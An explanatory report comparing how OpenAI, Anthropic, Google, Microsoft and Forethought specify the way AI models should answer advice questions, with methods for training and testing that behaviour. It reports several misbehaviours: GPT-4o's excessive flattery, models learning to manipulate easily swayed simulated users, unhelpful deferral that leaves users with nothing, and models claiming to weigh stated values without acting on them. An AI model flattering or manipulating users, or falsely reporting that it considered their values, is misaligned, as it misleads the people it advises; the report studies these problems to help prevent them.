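### Who can change the defaults

OpenAI gives every rule one of five levels of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developers who build products on the models can change developer rules. Users can override a user rule by saying so, and even hints in the context can override a guideline. In the 27 October 2025 version of its rules, OpenAI (2025) explained that it puts as many rules as possible at the lowest level to avoid being paternalistic. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to set aside the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, "I've got two minutes, which job?" should be enough to set aside a guideline about laying out trade-offs.

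The October 2026 revision moved the rule on side effects from the root level to the user level. The rule requires GPT to get explicit permission before its actions cause serious consequences beyond what the user asked for. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference because users could already give that permission. OpenAI also added a root rule that GPT must cooperate with people who have the authority to monitor, correct or stop it, and removed most of its detailed style instructions. The removed sections included ones telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, which Mowshowitz thinks were never really about style.

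Developers outrank users in this system, so the form of an answer may depend on a company the user has barely noticed. A careers website built on GPT could tell it always to name one job. A care-home referral service could tell it to ask about falls but not about grandchildren. In 2025 OpenAI gave developers broad latitude, reasoning that those who restricted their users too much would lose business. That argument is reasonable for restrictions people can see, but weaker for a slanted set of conditions, because, as OpenAI noted, users may not know that a developer has given any instructions. OpenAI has separately committed not to let anyone use its models for manipulation, but a referral service could slant its questions quite a lot before most people called it manipulation.

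### The sample replies of October 2025

Some of OpenAI's clearest guidance on the form of an answer comes from sample replies in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the Model Spec approves an if-then answer, in which the better choice depends on what the user is looking for. A user who wants to give a homeless animal a home has a reason to adopt, while one who needs to know how big the dog will grow has a reason to find a breeder. Neither condition includes a threshold, but most people can tell which one fits them.

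When a user asks "Should I break up with him?", the same version approves a deferral. This question is at least as value-sensitive as the one about the dog, so the different treatment needs a reason. One possible reason is that a wrong answer about a relationship can do more harm, and another is that the assistant knows nothing about "him". But missing information is a reason to ask a question or say which facts would matter, such as whether he frightens the user, rather than to defer, which gives the user nothing new.

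Under that version, the assistant should also take no stance on most moral questions and avoid false neutrality where there is no real dispute. It can follow both rules only if it can tell which disputes are real, and the example of slave-grown sugar suggests how badly it could get that wrong.

Its last relevant rule is to state an assumption instead of asking a trivial question. An assistant working out the $26 threshold could write "I've assumed you keep about 70% of each extra dollar after tax" and give the lower figure of $18. The user can correct the assumption if it is wrong. Asking what an hour is worth to the user is not trivial, because the whole recommendation depends on the answer. OpenAI had a test for telling the two kinds of question apart, though it appears in a passage about misunderstood tasks. The model should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the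 user's intentions and goals, and ask questions where appropriate.

The 2026 version kept the default of objectivity and the preference for leaving decisions to users. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* expressed that preference in February 2025 as helping people "make their own best decisions" without steering them towards an agenda. Mowshowitz reports that when a request is unclear, GPT should now cover all the possible meanings if it can, and check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. Covering all the possible meanings is roughly what an if-then answer does, although an unclear request isn't quite the same as a clear request from someone whose values are unknown.

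### Are the examples too easy?

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that in many of its new examples, so many considerations favour the approved reply that nobody could learn from it what to do when considerations conflict.

The lava cake example seems open to this criticism. Asking "is this a deliberate exception?" takes a few seconds, respects both requests and at worst delays dessert. Suppose instead that a user told GPT in January to talk them out of any job with long hours. In June their partner is out of work, they have offers for jobs A and B, and when GPT asks whether this is an exception they reply, "I don't know, that's why I'm asking you." GPT then has to decide how much weight to give the old instruction now that circumstances have changed, and whether to name a job. An example like that would show which consideration OpenAI thinks should take priority.

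Easy examples are useful because they show what a compliant reply looks like and give developers something to test against. The older pair about the dog and the boyfriend is also informative, because the two replies take different forms and a reader can ask why. Mowshowitz calls the old version of the document solid and sees the new one as similar in philosophy and practice.

### Anthropic's constitution

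Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. That emphasis makes the constitution less precise about which reply to give, but it covers evasion in more detail.

Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, though it may openly decline to answer. If Claude could have worked out the $26 figure, a reply such as "the choice depends on your priorities" breaks this rule, but an if-then answer that includes the figure does not.

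The constitution also favours frank advice that fits the person's situation, and it warns against caution that mainly protects the adviser. But Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions it would not make itself, help them reason independently, and be wary of promoting its own views. For the two jobs, a recommendation with a stated exception fits these demands well because it is frank and still shows the user where they might reasonably differ.

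Anthropic asks for more restraint on contested public questions. It compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant, roles that serve people on every side of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. If a user asks directly, it may politely decline to give its view while admitting that it has one. The restraint applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

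Admitting to a view and then withholding it is honest, but users may trust Claude less for it. In Silver and Shaw's experiments, people distrusted those who declined to take a side largely because they suspected them of hiding an opinion, and Claude would be confirming that suspicion. Withholding the view also leaves the user no better informed, so Claude needs to explain the arguments well.

### Microsoft and Google

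Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. It had not yet used the draft in training and meant a revised version to guide development from 2027. According to THE Journal's "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and finishing a task. Models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These priorities mainly concern AI agents that act for people. They forbid an agent to accept job B without permission, but they don't settle whether an assistant should recommend job B.

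Under Google's published guidance for its Gemini app, as of 2025, Gemini should respond with a range of views if a user asks for an opinion without sharing their own. This is sensible for a question about tax policy, but a user choosing between the two jobs would get a balanced survey, such as "some people would value the salary, while others would prefer the time".

### Forethought's proposal

The research organisation Forethought published *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* on 17 April 2026. The document offers draft text that a company could add to its own specification. Under this draft, the assistant should be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It will often need to ask questions first, but it should give a recommendation if the user wants one and it has enough context.

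The proposal doesn't define "enough context", but the earlier calculation can supply a rough definition. Let *p* be the chance that job B is better for the user, and *e* the share of users who would pick the wrong branch of an if-then answer. "Take job B" harms the $15 users who would have sorted themselves correctly and rescues the $40 users who would not. It is the better answer when

13,400*pe* > 10,600(1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)

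If one user in five would pick the wrong branch of an if-then answer, the assistant has enough context to recommend job B once it is about 76% sure of it. If only one in ten would, it needs to be about 88% sure. An assistant that explains its conditions well should therefore be more certain before it recommends, though the draft text doesn't make this obvious.

Much of the draft is about questioning how users frame a decision. People often present two options when there are more, as the user with the ageing father did, and the assistant should point out the others. When the stakes are unusually high, it can also ask whether the user should be deciding quickly, or alone. The proposed check is whether the user would thank the assistant for this, now or in hindsight.

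To arrive at the text, the author wrote out the advice they hoped to see in four invented scenarios and compared it with what ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini said:

| Who is asking | What the author wanted | What the author found |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company, deciding whether to pause development | More options, warnings about bias, a better process | Fairly bad: detailed strategic advice that rarely challenged the process |
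| Senator's aide, choosing bills to prioritise | Advice on the aide's criteria, plus an open mention of a pandemic bill that doesn't meet them | A couple of models mentioned the bill, but only in passing |
| OpenAI executive, dividing computing power between teams | Questions about the process, and the best arguments on each side | Overly opinionated and lost in detail |
| Product manager, restless at work | A question about the cause, and social impact as one possibility | Acceptable, but with too little interest in the cause |

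The general complaint is that models began detailed analysis when they could have recognised that they didn't know enough. The opposite complaint is that an assistant endlessly hands the decision back. Both can be right, because an assistant can write at length about a decision without finding out what it depends on.

Forethought calls these conclusions very tentative. The author spent a couple of days on the project and was the only judge of the replies, comparing them with their own ideal answers. Three of the four users are deciding about public affairs or the future of AI, which is far from what most people ask about.

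The ideal reply to the product manager turns into an if-then answer. The assistant sketches some directions and asks what is behind the restlessness. The user says the work is monotonous and they want something more meaningful. The assistant then lists four things people mean by "meaningful". Helping people they care about, or contributing to something important, suggests an organisation with a social mission. Seeing the results of their own decisions, or building something from scratch, suggests a different size of company or kind of role. Because the assistant asked first, these conditions fit the user better than any it could have written at the start.

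The most disputable part of the proposal is that assistants should sometimes raise benefits to society even if the user didn't ask about them. In the career example, the assistant brings up social impact as something the user might want. In the computing example, it leans towards giving more computing power to the team working on AI safety, and says this is partly because of the benefits to society.

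The argument for this is that a decent human adviser would mention such things, and that the assistant does so openly, with phrases like "one thing I'll flag separately", and holds back if the user would find it preachy. The argument against is that a model with very many users would be nudging all of them in the direction its developer thinks good. In March 2026, OpenAI gave a related reason for not training its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. It said that if models used OpenAI's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Mentioning a consideration is much milder than disobeying an instruction, so the objection is weaker against Forethought's draft, but it still applies because somebody has to choose which considerations the model mentions to everyone.

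### Three questions under each set of rules

Suppose a user asks which of two jobs to take, whether to end a relationship, or whether euthanasia should be legal, and adds no more than the bare facts. This table gives the reply that each document seems to favour:

| Document | Which job to take | Whether to end a relationship | Whether euthanasia should be legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | If-then answer, by analogy with the dog | Deferral | Main views, no stance |
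| OpenAI's revision, October 2026 | The main trade-off, with any assumption about the user in plain sight | Help with reflection, and the decision left to the user | Objective account, a side only on explicit request |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Frank advice without vagueness | Frank advice, and respect for the user's decision | Balanced account, with the option of openly declining to give a view |
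| Google, 2025 | Range of views | Range of views | Range of views |
| Forethought, April 2026 | Questions first, then a recommendation | Questions first, then a recommendation | No specific rule |

The documents agree most on the jobs example. An answer that gives the $26 threshold would satisfy all of them, though Forethought would probably also want the assistant to ask a question. They differ more on what the assistant should do when the user says "just tell me". Under Forethought's draft and Anthropic's constitution, the assistant should name a job if it has grounds for choosing one. OpenAI's current rules seem to allow this too, as long as GPT states its assumptions.

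The companies' rules differ most on the relationship question. The deferral OpenAI approved in 2025 answered a question that gave no details, and it would be a mistake to extend it to a user who says her husband monitors her phone. Anthropic's call for frankness handles her case better, as does Forethought's advice to state a disagreement directly, give the reason and move on. OpenAI's current rules for users aged 13 to 17 also ask GPT to involve a trusted adult when safety is at stake, as it would be for a 15-year-old with a controlling boyfriend. Following this guidance means saying more than "only you can decide", but it doesn't require telling anyone to leave.

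Whether to legalise euthanasia is a question about the law for everyone, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prefer their assistants to answer it with balance rather than a verdict. An if-then answer would fit this, but good conditions are hard to write. "If you think people have a right to choose when they die, support legalisation" nearly restates the question, like telling someone to take job A if it would make them happier. A more useful condition addresses something the user may not have settled: "If you would support it only with strong protection against pressure on elderly and disabled people, support a law limited to the terminally ill over a broader one." This tells the user which kind of law fits their concern without telling them whether to be concerned.

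The rules are rather unclear about one common situation. Suppose a user has read the arguments about euthanasia, has to vote in a referendum on Thursday, and asks how the assistant would vote. Claude may decline to answer. On Constantin's reading, GPT may take a side when asked, but a stricter reading would require the user to say which perspective they want. Under Forethought's draft, an assistant with enough context should give a recommendation, but the draft was clearly written for other kinds of decisions.

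### Whether the models follow the rules

All of these documents describe what a company or an author wants. OpenAI states in both the 2025 and 2026 versions of its Model Spec that its models do not yet fully reflect it. The best-known lapse came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, notes that OpenAI's own rules prohibited this at the time. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the compliance tests OpenAI has since built.

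There is little evidence about advice in particular, and it only partly matches the rules. Google calls for a range of views in its guidance, yet in Cahyono's test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often skipped the trade-off when it had a note that the user liked short answers. GPT-6 Luna rarely did, as OpenAI's rules would lead one to expect, but a test of five models can't show that the rules are the reason. Anthropic asks for frankness in its constitution, but it still had to train Claude specifically to flatter people less about their relationships. Users can't tell from the published rules which form of answer they will get.

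## How the choice of form could be trained and checked

To choose the right form of answer, an assistant has to tell apart questions that look almost the same, such as one from a user who has said what a free hour is worth to them and one from a user who hasn't. A developer can't teach this just by adding a sentence to the assistant's model specification. The developer also has to check the assistant's replies after training, because a reply can have the right form and still ignore what the user said.

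### One question in several versions

One way to teach the difference is to write several versions of a question and change only the part that matters:

| What the user says about jobs A and B | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Only the pay and the hours | Give the if-then answer with the $26 threshold, or ask a question |
| The same, plus "I'd pay $50 for a free hour" | Recommend job B |
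| The same, plus "I'd be glad of overtime at $15 an hour" | Recommend job A |
| The same, except that job A pays only $2,000 more | Recommend job B, since almost everyone values an hour at more than $2 |

If a grader marks each reply separately, an assistant that always says "take job B" gets two of the four right without reading the question. One that always gives the if-then answer gets one right. The developer should instead give credit only when all four replies are right, so that both assistants score zero. Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed small sets of this kind in 2020 for testing language software. On some of them the software did up to 25% worse than on the ordinary test questions, which suggests it had relied on patterns in the wording.

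The training set also needs harder versions. If every user named a price, the questions would be too easy, as Mowshowitz found many of OpenAI's new examples to be. The user who hasn't had dinner with their children since March should get a recommendation with a stated exception. Another user might write "please tell me to take job A" but say they would pay $50 for a free hour. The assistant should still recommend job B, and perhaps ask why they are hoping for job A.

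The developer must also decide how common each version should be. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, searched 10,000 opening messages from public chat logs and found 92 requests for personal advice, 23 of which (25%) involved a conflict between values. If nearly all the training questions ended in an if-then answer, the assistant might learn a fixed "it depends" template and use it on people choosing a café. But the developer shouldn't simply copy the 25% figure, because it rests on 23 messages and the search could find only conflicts that showed in the first message. The two-job question that gives only pay and hours mentions no values, so a search like this could easily miss it.

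### Rules that come with reasons

Suppose a developer trains a model on the rule "when a choice depends on the user's values, give an if-then answer." A model that follows the rule literally will give an if-then answer even to a user who has just said that a free hour is worth $50 to them. If the developer also trains the model on the reason for the rule, which is that users usually know their values and the assistant doesn't, the model has some basis for making an exception here.

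To train on such a rule, the developer can show the model the rule and its reason with each question, have it write several replies, and keep the ones that follow the rule. The developer then trains the model to write similar replies without being shown the rule. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a related method for safety rules called deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of the rules and reasons through them before answering. OpenAI is looking for new training methods to help its models absorb the principles of the October 2026 Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report.

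A model may learn to recite a principle without acting on it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, looked for this problem with DAISY, a collection of 4,941 dilemmas people might want advice on. They took the dilemmas from six existing collections, had GPT-4o paraphrase them, and removed any explicit mention of values.

For each dilemma, the researchers first asked the model whether good advice would encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten values, such as security, tradition and achievement. The model then wrote its advice twice, once straight away and once after four steps of written reasoning. Another program labelled the values that each piece of advice encouraged or discouraged. The researchers scored how well these labels matched the model's initial answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels would score about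 0.3.

GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered directly and 0.422 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 dilemmas, reasoning also lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B by about 0.04, but it raised Gemini 3 Flash's by 0.02. GPT-4o often mentioned power, achievement or stimulation in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice. For the user with two job offers, the promotion prospects in job A might appear in the reasoning but not in the advice.

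A low score isn't always a fault, though, because DAISY compares a model's advice with the model's own stated values, and good advice should follow the user's values. A fair if-then answer might also score low. If the model says that advice should encourage both achievement and security, then writes one branch for each, the labelling program could reasonably mark the answer as neutral on both.

The attempts to close the gap are more useful to a developer. When Rakshit and colleagues had a program compare GPT-4o's finished advice with its stated values and rewrite the advice, the score rose from 0.451 to 0.577 after two rounds. Repairing only the written reasoning raised the score from 0.432 to 0.444. The same labelling method both guided the rewrites and scored them, which probably inflated the larger gain. But in about two-thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties, people who didn't know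 which version was which also thought the rewritten advice matched the stated values better. A developer should therefore grade the answer the user will see, even if the reasoning before it looks sensible.

### What graders reward

Human raters can easily teach a model the wrong form. Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that people who rate replies for training tend to mark down those that express uncertainty. A rater with this habit would prefer "take job B" to the $26 threshold even when nobody knows what the user's time is worth.

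Telling raters to reward balance creates the opposite problem. An answer like "Both offers are good, and the choice depends on your priorities" would score well because it is balanced. A model trained to score well on HumanAgencyBench, which penalises pushing hard for one choice, might learn to leave every decision to the user.

A rubric, a written list of what earns marks, can make graders more consistent. A rubric for the choice of form should first have the grader decide whether the user's values matter and whether the user has already revealed them. If an if-then answer is appropriate, the grader can then check that the reply meets the three requirements for a useful one, starting with an option in every branch. Giving a mark for the word "if" would quickly train the assistant to produce the template.

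Graders may also mistake advice they disagree with for bad reasoning. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried to prevent this in a rubric that GPT-4o used to score the logic of advice from 1 to 5. They told it not to reward a reply for being kind, cautious or conventional, and to consider before scoring whether it would give the same score if the reasoning supported a different stance.

This didn't entirely work. When the researchers changed only the values the model was told to emphasise, advice based on personal values such as achievement and wealth averaged 3.68 for logic, compared with 3.86 for advice based on social values such as caring and tolerance. They think the grader was partly marking down the values themselves.

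Fifty-two people also scored a sample of the replies with the same rubric. They gave ordinary replies 4.10 on average and the most heavily personalised ones 3.88, while GPT-4o gave them 3.97 and 3.41. So some of the drop in quality was probably real, but GPT-4o's scores exaggerated it. The human scores are an uncertain standard, since the people agreed with one another even less than they agreed with GPT-4o.

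Showing a grader the opposite advice is a better check for bias than asking it to imagine that advice. A developer could write "take job A, because you want to pay off your loan and you don't mind long hours" and "take job B, because you want your evenings and you can manage on the lower salary", each for a user who had given those reasons. The two replies are about equally well reasoned, so if the grader consistently scores one kind higher across many such pairs, the developer has measured the bias and can correct for it.

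The rubric would also need changes before it could grade if-then answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instructed the model to take a clear side even when the trade-off was close, and their grader started by identifying the main recommendation. An if-then answer has one recommendation per branch, so the grader would have to score the logic of each branch separately.

### Rewards that wait for the user's next message

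In the earlier calculation, the clarifying question did best, the if-then answer came second and "take job B" came last. Many raters would probably reverse this order if they saw only the assistant's first reply, because the recommendation looks finished and the question looks like a delay.

Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi studied this problem in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), using ambiguous factual questions for which different people had different answers in mind. A program simulated how each person would reply to a clarifying question, and the assistant then gave a final answer. The researchers rewarded the assistant's first reply according to how well the final answers suited the different people. The answers matched what each person wanted about 5% better than when the first reply was judged alone.

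CollabLLM, which Shirley Wu and colleagues published in 2025, later extended the idea to longer conversations. It simulates several ways a conversation might continue and rewards a reply according to how well those conversations turn out. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with its help, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%.

Nobody can tell at the end of a conversation whether job B was the right job, though people can usually tell whether a document is what they wanted. The developer therefore has to rely on simulated users, whose answers tend to be too certain and consistent. A simulated user who has been given a value of $40 an hour will say "$40" when the assistant asks. Some simulated users should say they don't know what an hour is worth to them, and others should value it differently depending on how the assistant asks, as real people sometimes do.

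Rewarding the assistant for how users feel at the end can also teach it to flatter them by guessing values that support the choice they already favor. If a user sounds keen on job A, the assistant can guess that they value money, recommend job A and get a good rating for agreeing. OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's excessive flattery in April 2025 on an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

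The assistant could even learn to change what the user wants. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. An assistant that persuades users to value their evenings and then recommends job B will satisfy many of them. To guard against this, the developer should set each simulated user's values before the conversation starts and score the final choice against those values.

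### Changing the stated values

Once the model is trained, the simplest check is to keep the question the same and change only what the user says they value. For the two jobs, a tester can ask the question four times, saying that a free hour is worth $10, $20, $30 and then $50 before tax. The assistant should recommend job A at $10 and $20, and job B at $30 and $50. If it recommends job B every time, it isn't using what the user said, even if it begins with "Since you value your time at $10 an hour".

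In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran a check like this on medical advice. The cases came from 98,759 anonymised notes on patients in Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Software picked out 69 notes in which the patient's preferences seemed to matter and turned them into 22 short case descriptions. Basu used two of these. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

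Basu tested 13 versions of each of the two cases. Twelve included a statement about the patient's values, such as wanting the safest option or caring more about quality of life than length of life, and a control version stated no preference. Four models each answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials. They had to recommend a treatment, rate from 1 to 5 how aggressive their recommendation was, and report whether they had taken the patient's values into account.

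The main measure is how far the rating moved from the control version:

shift = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

Dividing by four, the distance between the ends of the scale, puts the result between 0 and 1. Basu also counted how often the rating moved in the expected direction for the eight statements that had one. For example, a patient who wants the safest option should get less aggressive treatment.

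| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Mean shift | Statements that moved the rating as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

All four models reported acknowledging the patient's values in every trial that stated any, excluding a few replies that the software couldn't read. Yet the ratings moved by only about half a point to one point on average. A patient or doctor who reads "given your preference for quality of life" therefore can't assume that the preference changed the advice. The models' default ratings also differed, so a patient who stated no values would have got more aggressive advice from GPT-5.2 than from Claude.

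The shifts are less alarming than they look because no model could have scored near 1. DeepSeek-R1 started in the middle of the scale, so it could move by at most two points, and its shift of 0.27 was more than half the largest possible. When Claude's and Gemini's ratings did not move as expected, they always stayed the same. That may sometimes be correct, since a patient with chest discomfort may need the same heart tests whatever they think about side effects. No doctor judged how far each recommendation should have moved.

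The study is also very small, and the models rated their own recommendations. A model could change its rating without changing the treatment it recommended, or change the treatment without changing the rating. The study is good evidence that a model can acknowledge a value without acting on it, but poor evidence about how often this happens.

Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the case of the patient with chest discomfort. Without any of them, the mean shift was 0.17 and four of the eight statements moved the rating as expected.

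| What GPT-5.2 had to do | Mean shift | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Score each treatment on several criteria | 0.23 | 5 of 8 |
| Report its own default leanings first | 0.23 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what it would recommend to someone with the opposite values | 0.23 | 4 of 8 |
| Follow worked examples | 0.23 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 0.15 | 4 of 8 |
| Have a second pass review the recommendation | 0.17 | 4 of 8 |

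None of these differences was statistically significant, and the best result was an improvement on one statement out of eight. The review couldn't have helped, because Basu recorded it without letting it change the recommendation. The instruction about opposite values, which is close to a request for the other branch of an if-then answer, made the recommendation move further, but no more often in the right direction.

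Two of the 12 statements were about the form of the answer. In one, the patient wanted to hear all the options and decide for themselves. In the other, the patient trusted the adviser and asked to be told what to do. Basu's main measures track how aggressive the treatment is, so they don't show whether the models gave these two patients different kinds of answer. A developer could repeat the test and count how many replies named one option and how many gave if-then answers.

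A sycophantic model would pass this check easily, since it changes its advice whenever the user says something different. The check also covers only values that users state, and many users don't state any.

### Changing details that shouldn't matter

A tester can catch some flattery and stereotyping by changing details that have no bearing on the choice, such as the user's name, spelling or mood, and checking that the advice stays the same. Basu cites work by Omar and colleagues, who collected 1.7 million language model replies to medical cases. The models' recommendations differed systematically when the case included certain labels about the patient's race, housing or sexual orientation.

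Such labels may not even help an assistant guess what someone values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used 152 real people's answers to a values questionnaire to measure how closely a model's advice followed each person's priorities. A score of 1 means the advice ranked the relevant values in the same order as the person, and 0 means no relationship. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.131 with no information about the person, and 0.133 when given their age, gender, politics and ethnicity. Telling it which two relevant values mattered most to the person, and which mattered less, raised the score to 0.372, while describing all 19 values in the questionnaire gave 0.292. To learn what matters to a user, an assistant would therefore do better to ask about the choice at hand than to work from a profile.

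The tester needs to compare the conditions as well as the options. An assistant might give a man and a woman the same $26 threshold but add a branch about promotion for him and one about childcare for her, which a test that records only the recommended job would miss.

A difference caused by chance can also look like bias. If the assistant recommends job B to 12 of 20 users with one name and 15 of 20 with another, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the same percentages held over 500 replies for each name, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

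The main weakness of this check is that somebody has to decide which details are irrelevant. Ethnicity has no bearing on which job to take, but age might, because someone two years from retirement has less to gain from promotion. A preference for short answers may reasonably affect how much the assistant explains, but shouldn't affect which job it recommends.

### Reordering the branches

The order of the jobs in the question shouldn't affect the advice, so the tester can mention job B first and see whether the assistant's default changes. The order of the branches in the answer could also affect which job users choose. To find out, the tester can show half of a group the branch for job A first and the other half the branch for job B first. If 55% of the first half choose job A and 45% of the second half do, the order changed the choice of about one person in ten.

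Graders need the same check, because their verdicts can depend on which reply comes first. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies in 2023, it gave the same verdict in both orders only about 65% of the time. Current models are probably more consistent, and a developer can remove most of the problem by showing the grader each pair in both orders.

An answer can pass this check and still be badly slanted by its choice of conditions, as both replies about the ageing father were.

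### Coverage of reasonable views

A tester can find what an answer leaves out only by comparing it with what other people would have wanted it to include. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if its reply covers the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public will accept at a given time.

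They distinguished this from two other ways for a model to serve people who disagree. A steerable model takes whichever perspective the user asks for, which is roughly what an assistant does when it recommends job B to someone who values an hour at $50. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would. This is useful for predicting survey results but bad for advice, because if 70% of people prefer job B, the model would recommend job A to a random 30% of users.

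Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned Overton pluralism into a measurement in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They asked 1,209 people in the United States how well replies from eight models represented their own views on 60 questions. They grouped people with similar views and calculated the share of groups that a reply represented well:

coverage = groups represented / all groups

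The models scored only about 0.35 to 0.41 on average, so a typical reply left most of the groups unrepresented.

A tester could use the same method for advice by asking people who have faced a similar choice what decided it for them. Suppose 60% chose a job for its pay and hours, 25% for the work itself and 15% for its location. The $26 answer covers one of the three groups, or 60% of the people. The 60% figure better estimates how many users the answer would help, but it gives little weight to a rare reason that matters enormously to a few people, such as a visa.

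Coverage alone is a poor training target. A model can raise it most easily by writing a longer answer that mentions everything, and a balanced survey can make people feel represented without telling any of them what to do. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable, and the example of slave-grown sugar shows the danger of leaving that decision to a poll.

### Whether users choose in line with their values

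Only a trial with real users can show whether the assistant's answers lead people to choices that suit them, because the other checks assess the answers themselves. A researcher could recruit people with a real decision to make, measure what they value, and randomly assign them to get a direct recommendation, an if-then answer, a recommendation with a stated exception, or a clarifying question. The researcher would then record what each person chose and ask a year later whether the choice still seemed right. Trials of patient decision aids already use a similar design.

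Such a trial would have to be large. If one form led 75% of people to a matching choice and another led 80%, the researcher would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing four forms would take about 4,400 people, all facing a similar decision. A developer couldn't repeat this for every new model, but could run one trial and use the results to choose which cheaper checks to trust.

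These automatic checks can overstate improvements. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, telling the model which values mattered nearly tripled the automatic score. Human readers' ratings of how strongly the replies expressed those values rose only from 4.44 to 4.62 out of 6. The two scales measure different things, but a change that readers barely notice may not affect many decisions.

The trial has a weakness too, because the assistant may influence the values the researcher uses to judge the choice. A questionnaire about values before the conversation avoids this problem, but it also makes people think about what they want, which may help them choose well whatever the assistant tells them. To check for this effect, the researcher could skip the questionnaire for some participants and see whether they choose differently. The trial also can't judge the choices of users who had no settled values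 before the conversation.

### What tests of the published rules cover

Companies already test whether their models follow their specifications, though these tests barely cover the form of advice. In February 2025, OpenAI reported its first results, in which its models followed the Model Spec considerably better than its best system had in May 2024. OpenAI thought changes to the rules explained some of the improvement.

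Guo and Wolfe published much fuller results in March 2026. They divided the Model Spec into 225 specific requirements and wrote 596 test conversations, each with a short rubric. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reply passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, OpenAI o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, passed 84% and 87%.

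The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is too large to be chance, although some of it may arise because OpenAI changed its rules after training GPT-4o. The two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking means little, because each figure could be off by two or three points with 596 tests. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was also the grader. The rubrics limit how far a grader can favour its own style, and the researchers checked them against sample replies that people had labelled, but a grader from another company would be more convincing.

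*SpecEval*, which covers 16 models from six developers, has a similar limitation by design. Its main scores come from having a company's model write replies and then judge whether they follow that company's rules. If the model misinterprets a rule, it may write a reply that breaks the rule and then approve it.

The main problem with using OpenAI's collection to test the choice of form is that it has fewer than three conversations per requirement. Guo and Wolfe describe these conversations as simple, everyday cases. A model that gives everyone an if-then answer could pass a test about whether to adopt a dog, and the overall percentage wouldn't reveal the habit. Adding the four versions of the two-job question, and passing a model only if it got all four right, would expose it. The results also came out seven months before the October 2026 Model Spec, so they don't show how well any model follows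 the current rules.

People outside the companies could learn more if they also knew how the training worked. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about developers' processes, and finds significant gaps in what is available. For advice, companies would probably help most by publishing the rubric their graders use. If answers earn marks under the rubric for sounding confident or for presenting both sides, outsiders can predict which way the model will err and test for that first.
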